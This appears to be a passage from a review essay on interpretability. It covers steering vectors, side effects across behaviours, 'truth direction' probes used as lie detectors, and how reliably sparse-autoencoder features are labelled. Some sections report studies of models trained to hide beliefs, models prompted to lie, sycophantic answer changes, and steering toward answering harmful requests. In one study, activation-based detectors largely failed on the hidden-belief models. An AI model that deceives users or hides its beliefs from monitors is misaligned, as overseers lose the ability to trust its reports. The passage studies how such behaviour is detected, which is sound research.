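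The model answered "entailment" every time, so it was right on nearly all the problems where the statement followed and wrong on all 4,957 contradictions. Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the average activation for its failures from the average for its successes, at layer 13 of 16. Steering with this vector raised accuracy on the contradictions from 0 to 100 per cent.

The vector might improve the model's grasp of contradiction, or it might only make the model favour that label. All the successes in the data were entailment problems and all the failures were contradictions, so the difference in means can't separate good reasoning from a preference for one label. The steering test used only problems whose correct answer was "contradiction", so a vector that always produced that word would also have scored 100 per cent.

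Their test for telling the two apart, called cross-rule transfer, has four steps:

1. Find related problems, with the same possible answers, that the model already gets right at least 95 per cent of the time.
2. Apply the vector to all of them.
3. Count how many answers become wrong, and how many of those are the label that the vector is suspected of favouring.
4. If accuracy stays high, classify the vector as a repair of the reasoning. If it falls and the favoured label dominates the errors, classify it as a label preference.

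On 500 entailment problems, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent, and 298 answers were incorrectly given as "contradiction". A test on unrelated subjects, such as trivia, would probably not have shown this, since "contradiction" isn't a possible answer there.

With only two labels, every wrong answer to an entailment problem is "contradiction", so the number of false contradictions doesn't show what caused the errors. The accuracy of 40 per cent is more informative, because a model that had lost the ability to reason and guessed at random would score about 50 per cent. Random and perpendicular vectors of the same length left the answers unchanged, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

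The best evidence comes from varying where the steering is applied. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Steering only during the reasoning fixed none of the contradictions, while steering only at the final label fixed all of them. On three other reasoning tests, adding a constant to the logit of the preferred label gave the same accuracy as steering with the vector.

Yuan and Vlachos write that no steering strength restored the contradictions without damaging the entailments, but a table in their paper shows 100 per cent accuracy on the mixed set of problems at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and 68 per cent at 1.5, the strength they used in the transfer test. The definition of the vector is also puzzling, because a vector from failures to successes should point towards entailment, yet adding it produced contradictions.

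If the table is right, adding the vector at low strength might have passed the transfer test, but that would not make the vector a repair. Suppose the model's logit for "contradiction" is lower than its logit for "entailment" by 0.2 on contradiction problems and by 2 on entailment problems. The model then always answers "entailment", although it already distinguishes the two kinds of problem. Raising the logit for "contradiction" by 1 gives the right answer every time, and raising it by 3 gives "contradiction" every time. The transfer test would classify the first change as a repair and the second as a label preference, although they differ only in strength.

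Researchers therefore need to compare the vector with a simple logit change at several strengths. Yuan and Vlachos recommend a checklist that includes this comparison and the vector's overlap with the output weights for the labels. For vectors that change one digit into another near the end of a network, such as the one that changes 4 to 5 in Qwen, the digit serves as the label.

### Side effects across behaviours

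The same approach extends to much broader concepts. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) towards answering harmful requests, away from hallucination, or away from social bias. They then measured the effects on other behaviours, using 17 datasets in all. They compared five steering methods, three of which started from a difference in means.

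Their measure of side effects, called entanglement, is

entanglement = √(average of (score with steering − score without steering)²)

where the average runs over all datasets outside the target. Squaring stops rises and falls from cancelling.

Side effects were largest for moral and political judgements and for social behaviours such as flattering users, favouring certain brands and trying to prolong conversations. For the worst affected group of behaviours, entanglement exceeded 10 per cent in Llama and was around 5 per cent in the other two models, while for reasoning it stayed below 2 per cent. Using only reasoning tests to measure a vector's general damage would therefore have missed most of its side effects.

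Steering towards harmful compliance consistently made social behaviours worse. Refusing less might itself cause a model to flatter more, so part of this effect could occur even if the direction is not mixed. The steering's effects on explicit bias and everyday morality ranged from severe in Llama to negligible in Qwen.

When Siu and colleagues steered against hallucination, Gemma's political answers moved left and Llama's moved right. Neither shift seems to be part of what "less hallucination" means.

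Two methods aimed at the same behaviour could also have opposite side effects. In Llama, both reduced the number of invented facts, but one also reduced contradictions of the text supplied in the prompt, while the other increased them. Because both methods targeted the same concept, at least one of these side effects must come from the particular vector or the way the researchers applied it.

Siu and colleagues tested two ways to reduce side effects. The first, which they used by default, was to discard directions that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. The second was conditional steering, which applies the vector only when a prompt resembles those it is meant for. For harmful requests, this worked as well as unfiltered steering and had fewer side effects. It worked less well for bias, probably because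 the bias questions were too similar to ordinary prompts.

Conditional steering makes an intervention safer but doesn't make the direction more selective, because the vector is still mixed wherever it is applied. In Llama, for example, conditional steering against hallucination still left the model partly willing to answer harmful requests and more explicitly biased.

### Rivals that nobody listed

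All these tests check only the rival concepts that someone thought to list. RAVEL has four to six attributes for each kind of entity, Mueller and colleagues used four concepts, and Siu and colleagues used 17 datasets. A subspace that changed both a city's continent and its climate could get a perfect RAVEL score, because climate isn't among the attributes.

One way to find rival concepts that nobody has listed is to ask a person or a language model how steered and unsteered texts differ, without giving them a list. Hiramatsu and colleagues found a push towards refusal inside an "unsafe" vector this way. The method depends on what the judge notices, and a judge who reads only the text can't detect a change that hasn't affected it yet.

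One can also measure the total change in the model's predictions, as Venkatesh and Kurapath did with the logits. If the predictions change far more than the listed concepts can account for, something outside the list has changed, though the measurement doesn't identify it.

If a concept accompanies the target in every available example, listing it does not let us separate the two. Separating them is easier in arithmetic because we can construct any sum we like. But a list of concepts taken from the schoolbook method would not include the carry potential that Wen and colleagues proposed for Qwen.

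## Has the "truth direction" kept its name?

The name is accurate only within limits. Several language models have a direction that separates true from false statements, even on topics missing from the examples used to find it. But the direction seems to track what the model treats as true, which can differ from what is true. In conversations, it can also vary with whether an answer follows instructions.

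### Statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark made the direction well known with *The Geometry of Truth*. They used short statements that a model could almost certainly classify as true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", as well as statements translating Spanish words. They also negated the statements about cities and translations by adding "not".

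They first used activation patching to find where LLaMA-2 models store the truth of a statement, replacing activations for "Chicago is in Canada" with those for "Toronto is in Canada". Patching the end of the statement affected whether the model then labelled it TRUE or FALSE. They then ran the models on statements alone and computed the difference in mean activations, true minus false, at the closing full stop.

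In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with over 95 per cent accuracy. The two datasets share almost no vocabulary, so the probes can't have relied on the topic.

Adding or subtracting the direction also changed the models' answers. Marks and Tegmark added it to the models' activations on false translations and scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones). In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction derived from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. Subtracting it from the activations on true translations scored 0.97 on the equivalent scale for making the model label true statements FALSE. The statements about cities had no TRUE or FALSE labels attached, so the direction is unlikely to be just a preference for one label.

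However, a control direction did surprisingly well, scoring 0.70 and 0.54. It came from non-factual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. In the Spanish translations, truth correlates at 0.95 with the probability the model gives the text, so this experiment can't easily distinguish "true" from "likely". In the negated translations the correlation is −0.89, because after "Paris is not in" a model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Repeating the intervention on the negated translations would be a better test, since a push towards "likely" should make the model answer FALSE more often.

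### Affirmed and negated statements

Earlier truth probes had already performed poorly on negated statements. A few months before, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had rebuilt a set of probes by Azaria and Mitchell in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Depending on the layer, these probes classified scientific facts with 81 to 83 per cent accuracy but negated facts with only 37 to 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

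Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain such failures with two directions. Their model of an activation is

activation = average + τG + τpP

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmed statement and −1 for a negated one. G is a general truth direction, and P is one whose sign depends on whether the statement is affirmed or negated. (Here G and P include their lengths.) Four statements show how the two get mixed:

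| Statement | True? | Do the city and country belong together? | Activation minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | G + P |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No | −G − P |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No | G − P |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | −G + P |

In this example, P indicates whether the city and the country belong together. For affirmed statements, this is the same as whether the statement is true. A difference in means from the first two rows is therefore 2G + 2P, an equal mixture of G and P.

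Suppose G and P are perpendicular. If they are equally long, both negated statements have a projection of 0 on this mixture, and a probe can't separate them. If P is longer, the false one, "Paris is not in France", has the higher projection, and the probe does worse than chance.

Adding the negated statements solves the problem. The average of the two true rows is G and the average of the two false rows is −G, so their difference is 2G. P cancels because it is positive in one true row and negative in the other.

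P cancels completely only when the training data contains equal numbers of affirmed and negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements about companies to training data that had about 16,000 affirmed statements, and accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent. With those proportions, a difference in means would still contain P at 93 per cent of its original strength. Their probes were small neural networks, so this calculation is only a rough guide to what happened.

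Bürger and colleagues used equal numbers of affirmed and negated statements and tested G in LLaMA3-8B. They measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a random true statement has a higher projection than a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that every false statement has a higher projection than every true one. G scored 0.98 on affirmed and negated statements together. P scored close to 1 on affirmed statements and close to 0 on negated ones, as the formula predicts.

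A classifier based on G reached 94 per cent accuracy on topics left out of its training. It also worked on German translations and on statements joined with "and" or "or". In role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem, it distinguished 49 lies from 55 truthful replies with 94 per cent accuracy. The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. This is strong evidence for a shared direction that a probe can detect, but Bürger and colleagues left interventions on it to future work.

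### One direction or one for each task?

The title *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) suggests that no truth direction is shared across tasks. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues trained probes on seven sets of questions, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Most probes did much worse on other sets than on their own. The exceptions were sets that test recall of general facts, where the probes did transfer.

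They had a model answer each question and labelled the activation by whether the answer was correct, rather than by whether a statement was true. Marks and Tegmark had explicitly excluded correct question answering from what they meant by "truth". A probe could predict correctness by detecting that a question is hard or that the model is uncertain, and difficulty may look quite different in biology and in arithmetic. The results count against a universal direction for correct answers, but much less against one for true statements. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) also found that directions for correctness differed between tasks, with no cosine above 0.31 in five models.

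"Orthogonal" also overstates how different the directions are. Azizian and colleagues call directions "near-orthogonal" when their cosine is below 0.5, but random directions in this space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Two of the general-knowledge sets had a cosine above 0.7.

An ordinary cosine isn't a good way to compare probes in any case, according to Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They weight it by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

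similarity of a and b = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. If the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the weighted cosine is 0.83, because activations vary so little along the second axis that it hardly affects either probe's output. The weighted cosine accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary one. This is partly to be expected, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. If one probe classifies those data almost perfectly, another whose outputs agree with it will usually do well too. Still, the result shows that a low ordinary cosine is weak evidence that two probes detect different things.

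Ying and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence for a shared direction. They wrote or collected statements of five kinds:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical
- logical
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical

In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind of statement worked well on the other four. But these probes scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, seems to have contributed to this failure. Probes trained on the first four kinds of statement had an AUROC of 0.74 on this flattery in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model.

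A probe can do well on several kinds of statement even if the model has no concept that covers them all. If one kind has a truth direction a and another has a perpendicular truth direction b, the sum a + b can separate true from false statements of both kinds. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets together and it did well on every one, but this is weaker evidence for a general truth direction than they take it to be. Azizian and colleagues found that training one probe on all their tasks worked about as well as adding up the separate probes. To test the name "truth", researchers have to leave a whole kind of data out of the training and see whether the probe still works on it. The probes passed this test on the five kinds of statement and failed it on flattery.

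Interventions did not support the general direction. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions, dataset-specific directions raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the general direction was derived partly from flattery data, whose own direction did even worse. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, detectable by a probe but not used by the model.

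Whether a shared direction appears also depends on the model and the layer. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the one for their negations in early layers, perpendicular to it in later ones, and finally the same. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in this model but aligned in the 70-billion-parameter version. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found consistent truth directions only in some models, mainly the more capable ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts and become unreliable when the model has to work out intermediate results. Failing to find a shared direction in a small model, in an early layer or for a calculation therefore doesn't refute the claim that one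 exists for recalled facts in a large model.

Patterns in text also give a reason to expect a shared direction. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, so a model can better predict what comes next if it represents whether the text so far is true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this property. The model first memorised individual facts and later developed a linear separation between true and false.

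### Truth, belief, common opinion or likelihood?

Even a direction that transfers perfectly may have the wrong name, because rivals of truth transfer too. A probe for likely text would do well on both affirmed cities and affirmed translations. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that could pass for truth in such data, including "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". Four names are the main candidates, and they give different predictions for statements like these:

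| Statement | True? | Does the model believe it? | Is it commonly said? | Is it likely in context? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is not in Japan" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A false fact that the model learned in fine-tuning | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A popular misconception that the model can correct | No | No | Yes | Varies |
| A wrong answer after a prompt that rewards wrong answers | No | No | No | Yes |

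There is fairly strong evidence that the "truth direction" doesn't just track how likely a text is. Marks and Tegmark's probes for likely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements on some datasets where truth and probability conflict, so the models must represent more than a sentence's plausibility.

Truth probes seem to track what the model believes when that differs from the truth. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts, and truth probes then tended to classify those facts as true, more clearly in multiple-choice questions than in chats. Stating the false facts in a prompt had the same effect, but it weakened more than the effect of fine-tuning when the researchers encouraged the model to question its beliefs. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) applied truth probes to models' own answers and concluded that the probes may capture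 belief rather than truth. The probes' readings helped to predict when a model would take back an answer.

"Truth" may still be the right word. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt a definition on which an internal pattern represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses it, and it can be wrong. On that definition, a belief represents truth, and a false belief represents it incorrectly. The name "truth direction" misleads only readers who take it to mean that the direction detects whether a statement is true even when the model is mistaken about it.

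"Belief" isn't a safe name either. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) describes 13 models trained to hold beliefs that they would not state. The researchers verified these beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Every activation-based detector did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

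The hardest alternative to rule out is that the direction represents common opinion rather than truth. Researchers need statements whose labels nobody disputes, and those are mostly things people commonly believe. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data can't separate truth from common opinion. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a related test comparing claims people believed in an earlier era with claims that were false even by that era's standards. The direction that separated the two groups was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe. So the probe probably doesn't detect whether a claim was ever widely believed, although it could still detect whether people believe it now.

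A model's answers can also depend on the role it is playing. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a role play in which the model came to praise the power of chakras and call itself a god. The factuality direction kept separating true from false answers to general questions, but the separation reversed for questions about the conversation's subject. If beliefs are taken to be stable, "what the model currently presents as true" would fit this result better than "what the model believes".

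### Truth or following instructions?

The most direct comparison of rival names comes from von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. (Bürger is one of the co-authors.) They built three test sets in which truth conflicts with another concept:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the model is more likely to give one.
- **A persona's belief:** the model plays someone who privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 = 13.
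- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for "7 + 6" in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the rule, and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

A fourth test used 15 personas, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Both the persona's false answer and the ordinary assistant's true answer followed the same persona prompt, so the prompt itself gave no clue. These are the AUROC scores for three probes in Llama 3.3 70B:

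| Probe | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance | Persona answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain statements about cities and translations | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 | 0.607 |
| The same statements in chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| With instruction-conflicting answers added | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

The first probe was trained on data modeled on that of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues. It did very well when truth conflicted with likelihood, but almost completely reversed when truth conflicted with compliance with an instruction. The probe may still have responded to truth in the second case. If truth raised its output by 1 and compliance raised it by 3, it would rank every compliant false answer above every non-compliant true one. The result does show that "truth direction" is a poor name in a setting where instructions affect the probe's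 output more than truth does.

Ying and colleagues ran a related test with the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person". They counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe for factual truth should therefore score near 0, and a probe for meeting the user's expectations should score near 1. Their truth probes scored about 0.55, which fits neither description. Their probe for all datasets did well on this test too, so it must have classified true statements as lies after this prompt and as truthful elsewhere. "Honesty towards the user" is therefore a more natural name for it than "truth".

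For the third probe in the table, von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which they asked a yes/no question, instructed the model to give the wrong answer, and supplied both answers, labelled by whether they were factually correct. Truth and compliance conflict in these examples, so they remove the influence of compliance much as negated statements removed P. The instruction also makes the wrong answer more likely, so these examples partly explain the perfect scores for likelihood and compliance. The score of 0.976 on persona answers is more impressive because the training data contained no personas.

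Other confounders may remain. Cooney had developed a probe that reads the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?" In Gemma 4 31B, this probe was nearly perfect on all three conflict tests but scored only 0.171 on the persona answers.

Von Klinski and colleagues also can't separate truth from the model's belief, because they discarded every question the ordinary assistant got wrong. They call their target the assistant's "default belief", which is a more accurate name than "truth" for what they tested. Running their probe on models fine-tuned on invented facts would show whether it tracks truth or belief.

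## Are the features of sparse autoencoders named more reliably?

On the evidence so far, the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are not generally named more reliably. An SAE avoids one common source of mixing because it doesn't start from two sets of examples that may differ in more than the intended concept. But someone has to label each feature afterwards, and the label can be wrong or incomplete even if the feature is not a mixture.

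### From an activation to a labelled feature

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. For an activation a, they compute

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns a into a long list of feature activations, f, and the function σ sets negative (and sometimes small positive) values to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, a column of W_dec, by that feature's activation and adds up the results. Training typically minimises a loss such as

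‖a − â‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activations, which favours using few features at a time. Some SAEs instead fix the number of features that can be active at once.

Nothing in this loss refers to concepts, but researchers hope that if a network builds each activation from a few concepts, the reconstruction with the lowest loss will use the same ones. A researcher comparing polite emails with rude ones could then discover a separate formality feature without having thought of formality. SAEs also find many features at once. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, includes dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features.

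Language models write most of the labels, because there are too many features for people to label. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A program runs the model on a large collection of text and picks out the passages where the feature is most active. A second language model then describes what these passages have in common.

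To test a label, they had another model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the average activation was higher for the first five. This is a lenient test, since a label would pass even if its feature activated on only one of the first five sentences and none of the second five.

### When the strongest examples are unusual

A feature that is active on one token in a thousand will be active 10,000 times in a collection of 10 million tokens, so its five strongest examples make up 0.05 per cent of its activations. If all five are about football injuries, the label will probably be "football injuries", even if the feature also responds, more weakly, to setbacks of every kind. Some labelling procedures therefore include passages with weaker activations.

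Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) warn in *A is for Absorption* that a feature's strongest examples may mislead. They measured how well features fit a label across all tokens, using a concept with an undisputed answer, the first letter of a word. In SAEs that use many features at once, the best feature for a letter tended to be active on most words starting with that letter, but also on many that didn't. In SAEs that use few features at once, it was active on fewer wrong words but missed more of the right ones. None of the SAEs did as well as a linear probe trained on labelled examples.

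The examples also depend on the text searched. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 "dead" features, which had never been active in the text used to label them, and activated 576. For 423 of these, a start-of-text marker followed by a single token was enough. Such prompts show that a feature can be active, but they are a weak basis for naming it because they are unlike ordinary text.

### Splitting

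A concept with one feature in a small dictionary may have several in a larger one. For example, "mathematics" may split into "algebra" and "geometry". In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L".

They detect splits with a probe that can use only a limited number of features. If allowing one more feature clearly improves the probe's predictions, they count that feature as part of the concept. By this measure, splitting was more common in SAEs that use few features at a time.

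Splitting doesn't make either label wrong, and two precise features may be more useful than one broad one. But splitting undermines the claim that a feature is *the* direction for a concept, because a researcher who removes the lower-case feature leaves the capital one in place. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that using only the features that correlate best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer that behaviour, and suggests adding split features.

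### Why the "starts with S" feature misses "short"

A feature can also fail to activate on inputs that clearly fit its label. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and it results from the penalty on feature activations.

Let s be the network's direction for "starts with S" and t its direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Ignoring everything else, the activation for most words starting with S is s, while the activation for "short" is s + t. An SAE can represent these in two ways:

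| Solution | Active on most S-words | Active on "short" | Penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | "starts with S" at 1 | "starts with S" at 1 and "short" at 1 | 2λ |
| Absorption | "starts with S" at 1 | "short" at 1.41 | 1.41λ |

In the second solution, the decoder direction for "short" is (s + t)/√2, so an activation of 1.41 reconstructs s + t. The encoder can keep the "starts with S" feature off for "short" by reading along s − t, which gives 1 for most S-words but 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". Both solutions reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours it.

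Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four perpendicular features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but it produced the second solution above when one occurred only alongside another.

They then found a real case in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 looked like a "starts with S" feature and was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

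To test whether the model used this component, they asked it for the first letters of words. Setting feature 1085 to zero reduced the lead of the correct letter, S, far more than setting any other feature to zero. After they removed the probe's direction from feature 1085, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect. A component that made up 1.4 per cent of the feature's squared length (0.12²) therefore caused practically all of its effect on the spelling task.

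Both obvious labels are incomplete. "Starts with S" has an exception, and "short" leaves out the fact that this feature also indicates the first letter. The strongest examples would all fit both labels, so they wouldn't reveal either problem.

Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, and more often in those with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. They counted a case only if the main features for the letter were inactive and one other feature had a much larger effect than the rest, so their rates are probably too low. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) includes a test for absorption, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of related concepts.

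The same could happen to a carry feature. Units digits of 8 and 5 always produce a carry, just as "short" always starts with S. If an SAE had a feature for "8 + 5 in the units", that feature could absorb the carry, and the feature labelled "carry" would not activate on 48 + 35. A researcher might then conclude that the network computes 83 without a carry.

### What activates a feature and what it does

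A label based on activating texts describes when a feature is active, not what steering with it does. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature, labelled "gender bias awareness", was active in discussions of gender bias. Raising its steering factor from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10 per cent and its age bias score by 13 per cent, although the feature isn't necessarily active in texts about age bias.

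Even the effect on gender bias might surprise someone who relied on the label, because awareness of a bias could be expected to reduce it. Anthropic points out that its automatic labels describe the topic of the texts that activate a feature, but not the direction in which the feature pushes. In another test, a feature for anti-abortion views increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for a feature about immigration. The scores were noisy because they came from ten sampled answers per question, and the post reports no comparison with random pushes.

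Gur-Arieh and colleagues later tested two methods of describing a feature's effects directly. One multiplies the feature's direction by the weights that turn the model's final activations into logits, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results. The other steers the model with the feature on 32 short passages and lists the tokens whose logits change most on average. A language model then turns either list into a description.

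To test these descriptions, they generated text while steering with the described feature and with two others chosen at random. A judge model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, which it would do a third of the time by guessing. Descriptions based on effects usually did better on this test, while descriptions based on activating texts were better at predicting when the feature would be active. Combining the two kinds worked best on both tests. Even with the best combinations, the judge picked the right texts only about 66 per cent of the time for features of the residual stream, and 45 to 50 per cent for features of the neuron layers.

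They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features where both had passed their tests. The descriptions were similar in 41 per cent of cases and had no clear relation in 13 per cent. In the rest, either the feature's effect was broader than its activating texts suggested, or the two descriptions complemented each other. For example, one feature responds to competition in business and finance and promotes words about war. Neither "business competition" nor "war" is a good label on its own, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

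Lists of tokens work badly for concepts that no word expresses. A feature for carrying in addition would favour 8 over 7 in one sum and 3 over 2 in another, so averaging its effects over many sums could cancel them out. In ordinary prose, the feature might have no meaningful effect.

### Input features and output features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature two scores. Both use the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most through the output weights. The input score is the share of the tokens activating the feature most strongly that are among these 20. The output score uses the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measures how much steering with the feature raises the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20.

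They scored 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in early layers typically had high input scores, those in late layers typically had high output scores, and few features had both. One feature in layer 8 of the smaller model responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word were "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced coherent sentences about hair.

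A feature with a low input score can still have a clear trigger. The feature that links business competition to war might score 0 because its activating tokens differ from the ones it promotes. We should expect such differences in a model that predicts the next word, since a feature that helps predict "school" should be active on the word before it.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, measured how often the two sides differ. They built an automated agent that describes what activates a feature, what steering with it promotes, and how the two are related. It tests each description and can revise it for up to ten rounds. Of 250 features in Gemma-2-2B, 215 ended up with acceptable descriptions of both sides, which fell into three groups:

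- In 29.3 per cent of cases, both sides expressed the same concept. One feature responded to building materials and promoted words such as "mortar" and "limestone".
- In 63.7 per cent, the concepts differed but had a clear connection. One feature responded to tourism and promoted destinations such as Malibu and Puglia.
- In 7.0 per cent, the evidence established no connection. One feature responded to "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst".

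The finding that 70.7 per cent of features had different concepts on the two sides depends on how finely one divides concepts. Many people would accept "tourism" as a label for the second example. A language model helped with the classification and the researchers reviewed it, but the independent human raters assessed the quality of the agent's explanations, not the classification. It is safer to conclude that completely unrelated sides are fairly rare, at 7 per cent here and 13 per cent in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' sample, while labels that cover only part of a feature's role are common.

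The agent's descriptions scored much better than those from earlier methods. Part of this lead is expected, because the agent uses the same scores to revise its descriptions. Its test for activating texts is stricter than Gur-Arieh and colleagues', since the feature must be active on at least 80 per cent of the prompts that fit the description and inactive on at least 80 per cent of similar prompts that don't. But a "starts with S" feature that misses one in twenty words starting with S would still pass.

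### SAEs against simpler methods

If SAE labels were reliable, researchers could look up a concept and use its feature to detect or steer it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AXBENCH* with 500 SAE labels for each of two layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model wrote texts that expressed each labelled concept. Competing methods learned a direction from 144 examples with and without the concept, while the SAE method used the feature with that label.

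Detection scores are AUROC values. Steering scores run from 0 to 2 and combine a judge's ratings of whether the reply expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
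| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing the SAE feature by using labelled examples, rather than by the feature's own label, closed about 90 per cent of the gap in detection between the SAE and the difference in means. The dictionary therefore usually contained a feature that could detect the concept, but it often wasn't the one with the matching label. Good detection doesn't show that the label fits the chosen feature, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

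The comparison is also harder on SAEs than on the other methods. If a label is wrong, the texts written from it won't match the SAE's feature, but the other methods can still learn from them. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to labels that tend to describe single tokens and miss abstract concepts. Poor labels are still the relevant failure for someone who wants to rely on them, though. Better feature selection didn't help with steering, where both SAE methods did worse than the difference in means.

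Arad and colleagues argue that SAEs steer much better if one discards features with low output scores. They repeated the steering test on Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means, original result | 0.322 | 0.158 |
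| ReFT-r1, original result | 0.630 | 0.401 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it came from repeating the test, since their own unfiltered scores were higher than the original ones. Compared with those unfiltered scores, the filter raised the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the difference between the original and repeated tests.

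The filtered scores also leave out concepts whose features steer badly, while the original scores for the other methods are averages over all the concepts. A fair comparison would test every method on only the concepts that remain. The filter helps a user recognise labels that are safe to steer with, but it doesn't supply a better feature for the concepts it drops.

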